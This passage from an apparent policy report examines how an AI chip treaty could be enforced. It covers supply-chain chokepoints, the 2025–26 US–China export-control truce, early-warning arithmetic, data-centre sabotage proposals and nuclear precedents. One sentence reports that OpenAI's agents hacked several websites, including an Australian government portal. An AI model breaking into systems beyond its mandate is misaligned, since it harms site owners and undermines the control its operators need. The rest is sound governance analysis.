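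A government accused of tampering could simply deny it by claiming that the inspectors had forged the evidence. Because that claim would call the inspectors' honesty into question, confirmation from laboratories they do not control would be more persuasive than another statement from them. The government could then change its story and say that the chips had malfunctioned, or that the treaty did not cover chips used by its armed forces. The treaty could make those excuses harder by listing the covered chips in advance and requiring members to report breakdowns within a few days. A government that had reported no breakdowns before the inspectors arrived would struggle to explain thousands of them afterwards.

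## Mutual dependence among chip-producing states

No country makes advanced AI chips entirely on its own. Each chip-producing state controls a production step that others cannot soon replace, and it could refuse to perform that step for a state that tampers with governed chips. A government accused of tampering can dispute the evidence for years, but it will still need new chips. If it controls a different step, it could refuse in return. This mutual dependence might discourage all chip-producing states from tampering, even without a Security Council vote or a tribunal ruling.

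Political scientists have paid more attention to one-sided leverage. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized interdependence*, argue that many global networks grow unevenly until most connections run through a few central points. A state with legal authority over such a point can use it to gather information. It can also deny an adversary access, which they call the "chokepoint effect". Their two main cases are the internet and SWIFT, the system banks use to send each other payment messages. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines weaponized interdependence as a condition in which an actor can exploit its position in a network "to gain a bargaining advantage over others".

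Dependence is mutual only for as long as both sides would suffer from a cut-off. When SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks in 2012, for example, Iran had no comparable network to close to Western banks. If one state could replace its rival's minerals in a year, but the rival needed eight years to replace the first state's machines, only the rival would still face a shortage after the first year. Replacement times therefore matter as much as market shares.

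### Who controls each step

American companies design most of the advanced AI chips and supply most of the software that engineers use to lay out the circuits. China has capable designers, including Huawei, but customers who switch to their chips often have to rewrite programs built for Nvidia's.

Factories print the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. ASML took roughly two decades to develop a machine fit for mass production, using light sources from California and mirrors from Germany. A newcomer would already know that the method works, but it would also have to replace those suppliers.

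TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips, which do the calculations, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. It also dominates the advanced packaging that joins these chips to high-bandwidth memory, and no other company matches its scale and yield. Only SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make that memory. Moving fabrication to another country is slow. TSMC announced its first advanced factory in Arizona in May 2020 and reached volume production there in late 2024, using a process it already ran in Taiwan.

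Japanese companies supply many of the specialised chemicals and silicon wafers used to make chips. China's strength is in minerals. It mined 60 per cent of the world's magnet rare earths in 2024 and produced 91 per cent of the refined output, according to International Energy Agency figures reported in The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026). It also made 99 per cent of the world's low-purity gallium in 2025, according to a US Geological Survey estimate reported in The Business Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026).

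Gallium is a by-product of refining aluminium ore, so refineries outside China could extract it if buyers paid more than the Chinese price. New supplies of yttrium, a rare earth, will take time. Kern (2026) reports in *Yttrium's 125-Fold Price Gap Looms Over Trump-Xi Talks In Shenzhen* that the Australian company Lynas does not expect to start production until 2028, and that an American company has delivered only samples from a demonstration plant.

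The replacement times below are rough judgments for a rich state starting with some relevant industry.

| Step | Main holders | Time to replace |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design and design software | United States | A few years for usable designs, longer for the software |
| EUV lithography | Netherlands | A decade or more |
| Advanced fabrication | Taiwan | About five years for an experienced company, longer for others |
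| Advanced packaging | Taiwan | Two to four years |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea, United States | Several years |
| Chemicals and wafers | Japan | Several years |
| Rare earth refining | China | Several years, with new yttrium output due in 2028 |
| Gallium | China | A few years |

The United States and its partners control most of the difficult chip manufacturing, and China controls materials that go into it, so each side has leverage over the other. A mineral shortage can stop a factory as soon as its stocks run out, but other countries can eventually open new refineries. A ban on lithography machines does damage more slowly, but the damage lasts much longer.

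### From chip controls to a truce

The 2025 confrontation between the United States and China is the best available test of this leverage. It began in December 2024, when the Biden administration tightened its limits on selling chip technology to China, and China then banned exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States (VOA, *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals*, 2026).

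In April 2025, after President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths. The United States responded in May by restricting sales of chip design software to China. It lifted those restrictions in July, after China agreed to speed up rare earth shipments.

At the end of September the US Commerce Department issued the Affiliates Rule. It extended export restrictions on blacklisted companies to foreign companies they owned at least half of, to stop blacklisted companies from buying through subsidiaries. In October China expanded its rare earth controls and added controls on some industrial diamonds and lithium battery technology, according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The International Energy Agency later warned that full use of the expanded controls could put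 about $6.5 trillion a year of production outside China at risk, Kern reports.

The Netherlands and China clashed over Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker owned by the Chinese company Wingtech. Nexperia makes simple, cheap chips that carmakers need in large numbers. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch government gave itself the power to block the company's management decisions. It cited serious governance failings and a risk that Europe would lose important technology, according to The Insider's *Китай арестовал активы голландского Nexperia по антисанкционному иску* (2026). In a separate case, an Amsterdam court suspended Nexperia's chief executive, Wingtech's founder Zhang Xuezheng, and put almost all the voting shares under independent management. According to court documents, Zhang had made Nexperia place an order of more than $200 million with his own factory in Shanghai, although its managers thought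 it needed less than $100 million.

China then restricted exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants, which mainly package and test the chips. The shortage disrupted car production as far away as the United States, according to CNews' *Китай наносит ответный удар. Заморожены активы мятежного производителя микросхем Nexperia* (2026). Control over packaging and testing gave China effective leverage, even though this work is not at the technological frontier.

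Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a truce in Busan, South Korea, at the end of October. The United States suspended the Affiliates Rule in exchange for China suspending its rare earth restrictions, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026). China also suspended its ban on gallium and the other minerals, and allowed exports of Nexperia's chips for civilian use. The Dutch government suspended its order on Nexperia in November.

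China did not suspend everything. The licensing rules of April 2025 stayed in force, as did a ban on exports to the American military.

The truce did not reunite Nexperia either. Its Dutch headquarters stopped sending wafers to the Chinese plants, and Wingtech reported a 94 per cent fall in revenue for the first half of 2026, according to the Chinese state media outlet Global Times (*China's Wingtech posts H1 loss amid Dutch restrictions on Nexperia*, 2026). The figure may exaggerate the damage, because Wingtech has also lost control of Nexperia's business outside China. The Chinese plants have started to approve domestic wafer suppliers (Tom's Hardware, *Chinese court freezes $318 million in Nexperia assets*, 2026). In November 2026 Nexperia said it was suing Wingtech and others for $2 billion, accusing them of building a rival supply chain, which Wingtech denies (Global Times, *Wingtech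 rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit*, 2026).

### What happened when the suspensions ran out

The two governments extended most of the suspensions for about two months. Trump and Xi had agreed in September 2026 to extend the truce until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *US raises concerns on China trade deal compliance*. On 9 November China extended its pause on the October rare earth controls. The Commerce Department's export control bureau, BIS, postponed the Affiliates Rule until 10 January as well, in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026).

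A week later the United States tightened its chip controls anyway. The existing export limits had not stopped Chinese companies from renting advanced American chips in foreign data centres. Under the new rule, suppliers need permission to sell advanced chips to data centres that rent Chinese companies more than the computing power of about 330 advanced Nvidia chips, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. China said the rule broke understandings between the two countries, and it threatened to respond.

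China's suspended ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports was due to return after 27 November, but on 24 November China postponed it until 27 January. The next day the United States announced plans for a 20 per cent tariff on Chinese goods over excess manufacturing capacity, and China reserved the right to take countermeasures. The truce had survived, but neither government had permanently dropped the measures it had suspended.

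Each side also accused the other of not fully honoring the agreement. Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, said some rare earths were arriving, but not in the volume or at the pace agreed in Busan. China complained about new American restrictions. A government can use slow licensing to apply pressure without formally ending a truce, and outsiders may struggle to tell deliberate delay from ordinary bureaucratic delay.

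### Restraint or enforcement for sale

Both governments held back measures that would have done great damage, and they kept negotiating despite new provocations. This supports the view that states able to hurt each other behave more cautiously.

But the Affiliates Rule was itself an enforcement measure, closing a gap that blacklisted companies could use. China obtained the rule's suspension by offering access to minerals, and the companies did not have to change their conduct. In National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026), lawyers advising exporters warn that the rule's start "may depend as much on trade diplomacy as on compliance policy".

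China could not get the United States to drop every restriction. The United States kept its ban on selling China the best Nvidia chips, though it licensed some weaker ones, and it issued the data centre rule only days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. The episode suggests that a great power can more easily get its rival to give up an enforcement measure that is new or optional than one the rival considers essential. American officials might consider a response to chip tampering essential, but they would probably disagree about how much of the response was essential.

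A state caught tampering could even create leverage by restricting mineral exports on some other pretext, then offering to lift the restrictions in exchange for a lighter penalty. A treaty could forbid members from reducing penalties in return for unrelated concessions, but it could hardly stop two leaders from making such a deal.

### Punishing a violator through the supply chain

If inspectors proved that China had tampered with its chips, the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea could stop supplying it with chips, parts and machines, and China's veto could not prevent this. If the United States were the violator, China could withhold minerals. Taiwan could hurt TSMC's American customers even more by stopping shipments to them, but it almost certainly would not, because it relies on American weapons for its defence.

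A serious cut-off could impose a large loss on the violator, but mutual dependence means the punisher could be hurt too. In the earlier example, tampering was unprofitable for a violator that kept part of its gain after detection only if it then lost more than about 5.1. A cut-off that made it lose 10 would be enough if it were certain to happen. However, if the punisher would lose 8 from the violator's retaliation, it would go ahead only if it expected to gain more than 8 from doing so. If the violator therefore saw only a 40 per cent chance of a cut-off, its expected loss would be 4, which is too small to deter it.

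The weaker party in a supply dispute may also relax unrelated enforcement. CNews reports that the European Union considered temporarily lifting new sanctions on Yangzhou Yangjie, a large Chinese chipmaker, because European carmakers might run short of parts.

The confrontation between China and the United States also hurts other countries. Japan received 4 tonnes of yttrium oxide from China in September 2026, down from 51 tonnes a year earlier, and by October was reportedly months from running out. Kern reports that a tonne cost about $1.15 million in Europe and $9,144 in China. China also had separate disputes with Japan by then, so the confrontation with the United States may not explain the whole shortage.

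The American data centre rule did similar damage in Southeast Asia. It requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts American-owned businesses that meet reporting conditions. Shares in two Malaysian companies exposed to data centre construction fell by nearly 20 per cent the next day, according to IBTimes UK's *China Threatens Retaliation*. Governments that expect such losses have a reason to oppose a cut-off, even if they disapprove of the tampering and had no part in it.

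A cut-off also leaves the violator's existing chips running. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research organisation Epoch AI counts about 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and attributes 1.12 million of them to China. China's chips are spread among many owners, and a frontier training run already took hundreds of thousands of chips in early 2025, but a government with a million chips could start one without new deliveries.

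Suppose the violator and its rival each have a million chips and would normally increase their stocks by 50 per cent a year. If the violator's supply is cut off completely, it will have about 82 per cent as many chips as its rival after six months and 44 per cent after two years. That is a severe long-term penalty, but a forbidden training run may take only a few months. If the run gives the violator a lasting advantage, the shortage will come too late to prevent it.

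Aarne and Petrie suggest a faster form of mutual dependence, in which each bloc could disable many of the other's chips by refusing to renew their operating licences. This would affect chips already installed, except those on which the violator had disabled the licence check.

### How close China is to making its own chips

States become less dependent on one another as they replace what others have withheld. In April 2025 Aarne and Petrie wrote that no state had a complete domestic supply chain for frontier chips. The evidence from 2026 suggests that China still lacked one.

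The best sign of whether China is becoming self-sufficient in AI chips is how much computing power its companies seek abroad. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated that remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, according to Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. If domestic factories were meeting demand, that share would probably be falling. The November rule may now reduce it regardless of domestic supply, so a lower figure in 2027 would not prove that China had become self-sufficient.

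The same article reports a claim by Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, that DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other Chinese companies developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States bars from export to China. He presented his evidence in a social media post, so it needs confirmation. If he is right, leading Chinese developers still rely on American designs, but the United States has failed to withhold them and has little power over developers who can rent or smuggle the chips.

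China's largest known gap is in lithography. ASML has never delivered an EUV machine to China, so Chinese factories make AI chips with older machines, at higher cost and with more defects. Press reports in December 2025 described a Chinese prototype that could produce EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. ASML took more than a decade to get from a prototype to reliable mass production.

China has made more progress with older kinds of chip. Nexperia's Chinese plants, for example, looked for domestic wafers after the Dutch headquarters stopped deliveries. Each use of a chokepoint gives the target a reason to find another source. Countries that depend on Chinese rare earths have the same incentive, but Japan was still short of yttrium sixteen years after a territorial dispute first interrupted its supplies from China.

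In late 2026, China was still dependent enough that a cut-off would hurt it badly over several years. A treaty signed now could use that dependence for a while, but the dependence may not last as long as the treaty.

### Spreading production deliberately

Governments could try to preserve mutual dependence. In a footnote, Aarne and Petrie suggest distributing supply chains so that "no single state or bloc can independently produce chips". They do not develop the idea, but a state that needed its rival for a step in chip production could not leave an agreement by making its own ungoverned chips.

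The suggestion is much harder to carry out because it refers to blocs rather than individual states. Production is already spread among several states, but the United States and its partners could probably make advanced chips without China once they had replaced the minerals it supplies. To keep the two sides dependent on each other, the United States and its partners would have to leave China a production step that remained difficult to copy, and China would have to stop trying to copy theirs. Both sides now spend heavily to reduce their dependence on each other.

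Security components might be an easier place to start. Aarne and Petrie describe an arrangement in which each bloc makes the protective enclosures for the other's AI chips, so each has a strong motive to make them hard to defeat. Each bloc would then depend on the other for new governed chips. Either bloc could still make ungoverned chips, so inspectors would have to watch the factories.

Spreading production would also let each state that controls a production step cut off supply to all the others, including those that had done nothing wrong. A war, an earthquake or a trade dispute could also interrupt supply. Members would want to keep large stocks of parts for such emergencies, but these would weaken the threat of a cut-off. A state with two years' worth of memory and minerals could tamper with its chips and ignore a cut-off for that long. A treaty would have to limit and inspect these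 stocks as well as the chips. Kern quotes a metals analyst who says nobody has a clear view of how much yttrium is in warehouses today.

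## Early warning between rivals

Cutting off supplies hurts a violator slowly, perhaps only after a forbidden training run has finished. The violator's rival may care less about punishment than about early warning, which means using verification to learn of a violation while there is still time to limit the harm.

Early warning requires less agreement among states than punishment does. A treaty body has to persuade most of its members before it can make a finding, and the accused state may be one of them. A government that only wants to protect itself can act on evidence that is too secret to publish or too weak to persuade others, and a Security Council veto cannot stop it. A warning can also be useful when the prospect of detection has not deterred the violator.

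### From surprise attack to nuclear safeguards

The idea grew out of the fear of a surprise nuclear attack. In 1958 Western and Soviet-bloc experts met in Geneva for more than a month to discuss how observers might spot preparations for one, but they reached no agreement. *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), by the economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin, defined arms control as military cooperation between potential enemies, partly to make war less likely. If each side expects to see an attack coming, it has less reason to strike first in a crisis. This kind of cooperation can work between governments that distrust each other and have no court with authority over them.

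In *Reimagining Nuclear Arms Control* (2021), Acton, MacDonald and Vaddi return to this broad definition. They propose, for example, that China, Russia and the United States notify one another of missile and space launches, because a country with a new early-warning system might mistake a test for an attack.

Under the US Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978, officials deciding whether another country may reprocess American-supplied nuclear fuel must give the most weight to whether the United States would get "timely warning" of any diversion, meaning warning well before the other country could turn the material into a bomb.

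The IAEA's standard agreement aims for "timely detection". The agency estimates that a state could turn plutonium metal into bomb components in seven to ten days, but its traditional goal was to detect a diversion of such material within about a month, so inspectors could meet the goal and still be too late. The 2015 deal with Iran also tried to lengthen the breakout time, meaning the time Iran would need to produce enough uranium for one bomb. American officials said the deal would raise it from two or three months to at least a year.

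By this standard, verification succeeded in the case of the Krasnoyarsk radar. The radar was still unfinished when members of Congress visited in 1987, four years after the United States found it. It would have mattered most as part of a nationwide missile defence, which would have taken years longer to build. The United States therefore had time to keep pressing for the radar's removal.

### When a warning comes in time

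Let *D* be the time between the start of a violation and its detection, *R* the time the injured state needs to respond, and *B* the breakout time. A warning comes early enough when

D + R < B.

The warning time is *B* − *D*, so it has to be longer than *R*.

Suppose a treaty forbids a training run of 10^27 operations. A violator has 100,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations a second. The run takes

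10^27 / (10^5 × 4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^7 seconds,

or about 290 days. On a million chips it takes 29 days. For simplicity, assume that the violator gains a lasting advantage when training ends, that its rival needs 60 days to detect the violation, and that the rival then needs 90 days to respond.

| Operations in the forbidden run | Chips used | Breakout time | Warning time | Enough for a 90-day response? |
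|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 | 100,000 | 290 days | 230 days | Yes |
| 10^27 | 200,000 | 145 days | 85 days | No |
| 10^27 | 1,000,000 | 29 days | None | No |
| 5 × 10^26 | 100,000 | 145 days | 85 days | No |
| 10^28 | 1,000,000 | 290 days | 230 days | Yes |

With these times, the warning comes early enough only if the violator uses fewer than about 193,000 chips. With a million chips, training ends a month before anyone notices. Even immediate detection would leave only 29 days for a response that takes 90, so the rival would have to speed up both detection and response.

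The time inspectors take to detect a violation is rarely fixed. Suppose they arrive at random, every 60 days on average, and always notice tampering. With 100,000 chips, they must arrive within the first 200 days to leave 90 for the response, and the chance that they do is 1 − e^(−200/60), or 96 per cent. With a million chips, even a state that could respond in two weeks would have only a 22 per cent chance of a timely warning. To raise that chance to 90 per cent, inspectors would have to visit about every six and a half days on average.

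Reports from the chips themselves could arrive much sooner. If a violator disabled the reports, its rival would notice within hours that they had stopped, but would still have to rule out a breakdown. If the violator found a way to send false reports, the rival might not find out until an inspector came.

The breakout time also depends on algorithms. If a better training method needed half as many operations, the run on 100,000 chips would take 145 days and the warning would come slightly too late. Harack and colleagues deliberately start from the pessimistic assumption that algorithms may improve quickly. The violator may also keep its best methods secret, so its rival could overestimate the breakout time even if it is right about the chips.

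A state could also shorten its breakout time legally. If the treaty allowed runs of up to 5 × 10^26 operations, a state that wanted a model trained with 10^27 could do half the work in front of the inspectors before it began to cheat. Iran's uranium enriched to 60 per cent created a similar problem, since most of the work of enriching it to weapons grade was already done.

Warning time depends mostly on the chips a state has already installed. A state that runs a million chips on permitted work can switch them to a forbidden run almost at once, whereas building or smuggling that many would take a long time and may attract attention. A treaty could keep the breakout time long by limiting how many chips each state may connect. However, Harack and colleagues assume that developers will learn to train large models across many separate data centres with little loss of efficiency, in which case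 dividing the chips among buildings would not help much.

A violator may finish training well before it gains a lasting advantage, because it still has to test the model and put it to use. If that took six months, the breakout time on a million chips would be about 210 days, and a 60-day detection time would again leave enough warning for a 90-day response. Relying on those months would be risky, since a government that broke a treaty to get a model might use it before testing was complete.

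### What a warned state could do

The response time depends on what the injured state does. It could respond by starting the same training run. If both sides have 100,000 chips and the injured state starts on day 60, it will finish 60 days after the violator. To finish at the same time, it would need about 26 per cent more chips than the violator, or just over twice as many if it spent another 90 days preparing after day 60. A 60-day delay may not matter if the violator can do nothing decisive in that time. But if chips enforced the treaty's rules, the injured state would also have to unlock its own chips before it could start.

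The injured state might have to leave the agreement before it could lawfully match the violation. Arms treaties usually require notice of withdrawal, which was six months for the INF Treaty and is three months for the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. Six months' notice would make even a good warning useless in most of the cases in the table. A treaty on governed chips could instead let a member suspend its obligations within days of credible evidence that a rival had cheated.

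Such a clause would make it easier to leave on a pretext. Acton and colleagues describe the United States as worried about Russia's habit of violating arms control agreements, and Russia as worried about the American habit of abandoning them. A partial safeguard would be to require the departing state to show its evidence privately to the other members, without letting them delay its departure.

The injured state could also harden its defences, for example by repairing weaknesses in its computer networks and disconnecting its most important military systems from outside networks. This would make some uses of the forbidden model less dangerous, though it would not stop the model itself. Hardening can begin on weaker evidence than the other responses require, because it does little damage if the warning turns out to be false.

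A response is worthwhile when the chance that the violation is real exceeds the loss from responding divided by the loss the response would prevent. Suppose a state would lose 1 by hardening but prevent a loss of 5. Hardening is worthwhile once the chance exceeds 20 per cent. If sabotage would prevent a loss of 25 but provoke retaliation that causes a loss of 20, the chance must exceed 80 per cent. Collecting the extra evidence takes time, so a state makes better use of its warning if it begins hardening at once and keeps harsher responses in reserve.

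### Sabotage

The most aggressive proposed response comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer. They argue that a state seeking sole control of vastly superior AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Rivals could start by spying on the project and covertly spoiling its training runs. If that failed, they could launch cyberattacks on the power supply or cooling, and ultimately bomb the data centres.

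Hendrycks and his co-authors think this threat already restrains the leading states. They want governments to make this restraint more stable by agreeing on the steps of escalation and building data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

Sabotage is attractive because it could be fast. In the million-chip example, an attack that took a few days might be the only way to stop a 29-day training run, if someone detected the run in its first weeks. But the attacker would probably need secret access to the rival's systems before any violation occurred. If inspectors found that access, it would look very much like tampering by the state claiming to defend the treaty.

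Critics doubt that rivals could judge when to attack. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that outsiders cannot reliably tell how close a project is to a decisive advance, partly because chips and electricity use are poor guides to progress. Rivals might attack too late, or attack a project that posed no such danger. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute accepts more of the theory, but argues in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that states would need to draw their red lines much earlier, while they could still see a violation and stop it. Governed chips and inspections could help with both problems by showing how much computation a state was using, even if they couldn't show how capable the resulting model was.

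The comparison with nuclear deterrence also has a serious weakness. A government threatens nuclear retaliation for an unmistakable attack, but it would have to carry out sabotage before suffering any harm, perhaps on disputed evidence, against a nuclear-armed state that could strike back.

In the early 1960s the United States faced a similar choice over China's nuclear programme. It had years of warning, and officials under Presidents Kennedy and Johnson considered air strikes, covert sabotage and joint action with the Soviet Union. Soviet leaders showed no interest, and in September 1964 Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked attack. China tested its first bomb a month later. The United States held back even though China was much weaker and did not yet have a nuclear weapon, so an American or Chinese threat to bomb the other's data centres today would be harder to believe.

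Covert sabotage is more plausible but may not gain much time. The Stuxnet computer virus, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010. Iran replaced them, and its stock of enriched uranium kept growing. A delay of a few months could still help if the injured state used it to catch up or prepare its defences. But if the violator responded to sabotage by moving its chips to a hidden site, the next warning might come later or not at all.

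### What monitoring reveals to a rival

Early warning depends on seeing what a rival is doing, and the rival may fear that this knowledge will help an attacker. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman conclude that monitoring is the main obstacle to agreements to end arms races that waste a great deal of money and leave neither side better off. Monitoring has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that it endangers the state's security. In some cases no level of monitoring does both, and states then keep arming even if each would prefer a treaty that both obeyed.

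They find this trade-off in the arms races between great powers before the Second World War, the Cold War, and the dispute over Iraq's weapons after 1991. They estimate that these rivalries account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries. In Iraq, the clearest example of the danger, inspectors needed access to sensitive sites to find hidden weapons, but the same access could reveal how Saddam Hussein protected himself. American intelligence used the inspections to spy on his security forces, and the United States and Britain bombed some of those forces in December 1998.

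Inspectors of governed chips could expose a state in the same way. They would learn where the chips were and how the data centres got their power, and a saboteur would want the same information. A government that relied on the threat of sabotage would therefore give its rival a reason to refuse the inspections on which early warning depends. Hendrycks and his co-authors favour greater transparency between rivals, but their proposed response makes it more dangerous for a state to be transparent.

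AI is also hard to monitor because the same chips can serve hospitals, intelligence agencies and armies. Harack and colleagues call the trade-off between monitoring and security the central political challenge for some AI agreements. They judge that states cannot yet verify rules about the computations in each other's data centres, but could after five years of serious effort. Their approach would use verification hardware and a data centre that both sides had checked, where programs could test compliance without showing either government the other's secrets. If this works, it could allow much closer monitoring without making the monitored state less safe. It would not hide the location of the data centres, though satellites can already find most of the large ones.

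Nuclear experts have designed checks that reveal less sensitive information. Acton and colleagues propose that Russia and the United States inspect pairs of empty warhead storage sites. The host would help choose the sites and could cover sensitive equipment. Inspectors would have twelve hours to check with radiation detectors that no warhead was present. Acton and colleagues also propose that Russia measure the speed of American missile interceptors with its own instruments, from a ship near the test site in Hawaii. American critics would probably object that this gave away military secrets, but Acton and colleagues think knowing the speed would not help Russia defeat the interceptors.

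Similar limits could apply to governed chips. Inspectors might check the seals on a rack while a cover hid the rest of the room, or receive only the total amount of computation without learning its purpose. But if mutual-consent rules let the host refuse a site, as in the plan for empty storage sites, the host could also delay an urgent inspection. Acton and colleagues accept that frequent refusals would probably destroy the arrangement. For early warning, even one refusal could be damaging if the run took only 29 days. A treaty could make an unexplained refusal grounds for hardening defences immediately, without treating it as proof of a violation.

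### The US–China talks of 2026

The United States and China held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, as part of their regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). When President Xi visited Washington that month, the two governments announced that they would continue the dialogue and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which differ slightly. The American text refers to "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term, while the Chinese text refers to AI. The American text promises another exchange "by November 2026", and the Chinese text promises it in November.

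The two governments had set the exchange for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* from the Taiwanese news site UDN. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as planned for that month. Whether it took place is unconfirmed. Trump and Xi did discuss AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, where Xi called for coordination to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)).

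The dialogue is for exchanging views on risks and benefits, and the incident channel is for sending messages. As announced, neither includes verification, such as inspections or declarations of chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the talks for the United States, said on 10 November that he also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, as quoted in ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Learning how a rival tests its models could help experts design future checks, but it would not show whether the rival had tested a particular model.

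The channel could prevent a false alarm. OpenAI's agents had hacked into several websites that year, including an Australian government portal. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche pointed out that if something similar happened between the United States and China, it was unclear how either government would convince the other that it was not a deliberate attack. In the same article, an investor asked what would count as an "incident" and who would answer at each end. If the governments counted unexplained chip failures as incidents, one could report a breakdown before the other mistook it for tampering. But the channel would carry only what a government chose to disclose, so a violator could stay silent or lie.

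A separate understanding about military AI also lacks verification. Bessent said after the Shenzhen meeting that Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks included the agreement. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

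Trump's position was unclear. Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026) reports that on 19 November he told Asian and Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. Yet Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a Fox News report from the same day in which he said that both he and Xi wanted regulations. He might accept a deal between two governments while rejecting a global body, but neither statement commits him to admitting Chinese inspectors. The Straits Times quoted Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, as calling an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

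A channel also works only while both governments use it. China suspended a hotline with the United States in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House, visited Taiwan. In November 2023, the two countries agreed to restore it, but they made little use of it afterwards, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. Military officials from both countries met in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026 to discuss better crisis communication. The AI channel may be even easier to interrupt because the AI talks are part of the trade consultations, where the two governments are also arguing over chips and minerals.

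## Exemptions for favoured partners

Early warning works between rivals because each wants to know what the other is doing. But the United States or China may prefer not to know about tampering by an ally, and might ignore it or exempt the ally from the rules beforehand.

A partner exemption is a lighter rule, waiver or licence that a state receives because of its relationship with those who run the regime. It can extend a great power's protection to states that have no veto. Russia protected Syria after it had been accused, by vetoing Security Council action over its chemical weapons, whereas an exemption protects an ally before there is any violation to find.

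Members of a regime can exempt a partner by writing a waiver into the rules, where everyone can read the terms. Officials of one government can instead grant licences case by case, and refuse the next one without changing any rule. Governments can also fail to object to what a partner does, which leaves no terms for the partner to break and no document to revoke.

### India's nuclear waiver

India tested a nuclear device in 1974, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. In response, governments that export nuclear technology formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to agree on common export rules. Since 1992 these rules have barred most nuclear sales to countries that do not admit IAEA inspectors to all their nuclear facilities, apart from the five recognised nuclear-weapon states. India did not qualify. It had refused to join the non-proliferation treaty,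 which it considered discriminatory.

In 2005 President George W. Bush promised to seek an exception for India from the Nuclear Suppliers Group's export rules. His administration wanted closer relations with India, partly to balance China, and India was short of uranium for its power stations. The group then had 45 members and decided by consensus.

In August 2008, the Nuclear Suppliers Group met to consider a waiver allowing nuclear trade with India, but the meeting ended without agreement after members proposed dozens of amendments. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand, among the most persistent critics, wanted trade to stop if India tested another weapon. They also wanted to keep India from buying the technology for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium. Senior American officials telephoned the reluctant governments. On 5 September, India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, publicly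 repeated his country's voluntary promise not to test, and the group approved the waiver the next day.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group's waiver lets members sell India reactors, fuel and related technology for civilian facilities under IAEA inspection. In return, India agreed to separate its civilian facilities from its military ones, admit inspectors to the civilian ones, match the group's export controls and maintain its moratorium on nuclear testing. If India tests, the waiver does not end automatically, though members can consult about what to do. American law is stricter, because its authorisation for nuclear trade with India lapses after a test.

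India put 14 of its 22 reactors, built or under construction, on the civilian list, which opened them to inspection. Earlier supply contracts already required inspections at six of those 14, so the list extended them to only eight more. The eight reactors left off the list stayed outside inspection and available for military use.

Mohamed ElBaradei, who then headed the IAEA, supported the deal because India was not going to give up its weapons and he preferred to have it partly inside the system. Supporters also pointed out that India had not sold nuclear weapons technology to other countries. Critics replied that India was getting the main commercial benefit of the treaty without giving up the bomb, and that imported fuel would let it save its own uranium for weapons.

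Pakistan asked for the same treatment, and the United States refused, mainly because the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan had sold nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. By 2010 China had agreed to build two more reactors for Pakistan at Chashma, and it later built two larger ones near Karachi. China had joined the suppliers' group in 2004, and the group's rules did not allow new sales of this kind. China claimed that an agreement made before it joined covered the sales. The United States disputed this but did not stop them.

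The timing of China's reactor sales to Pakistan suggests that the India waiver made it harder for other members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group to object. It doesn't prove that the waiver caused the sales, because China had been building reactors in Pakistan since the 1990s. All the new reactors are under IAEA inspection.

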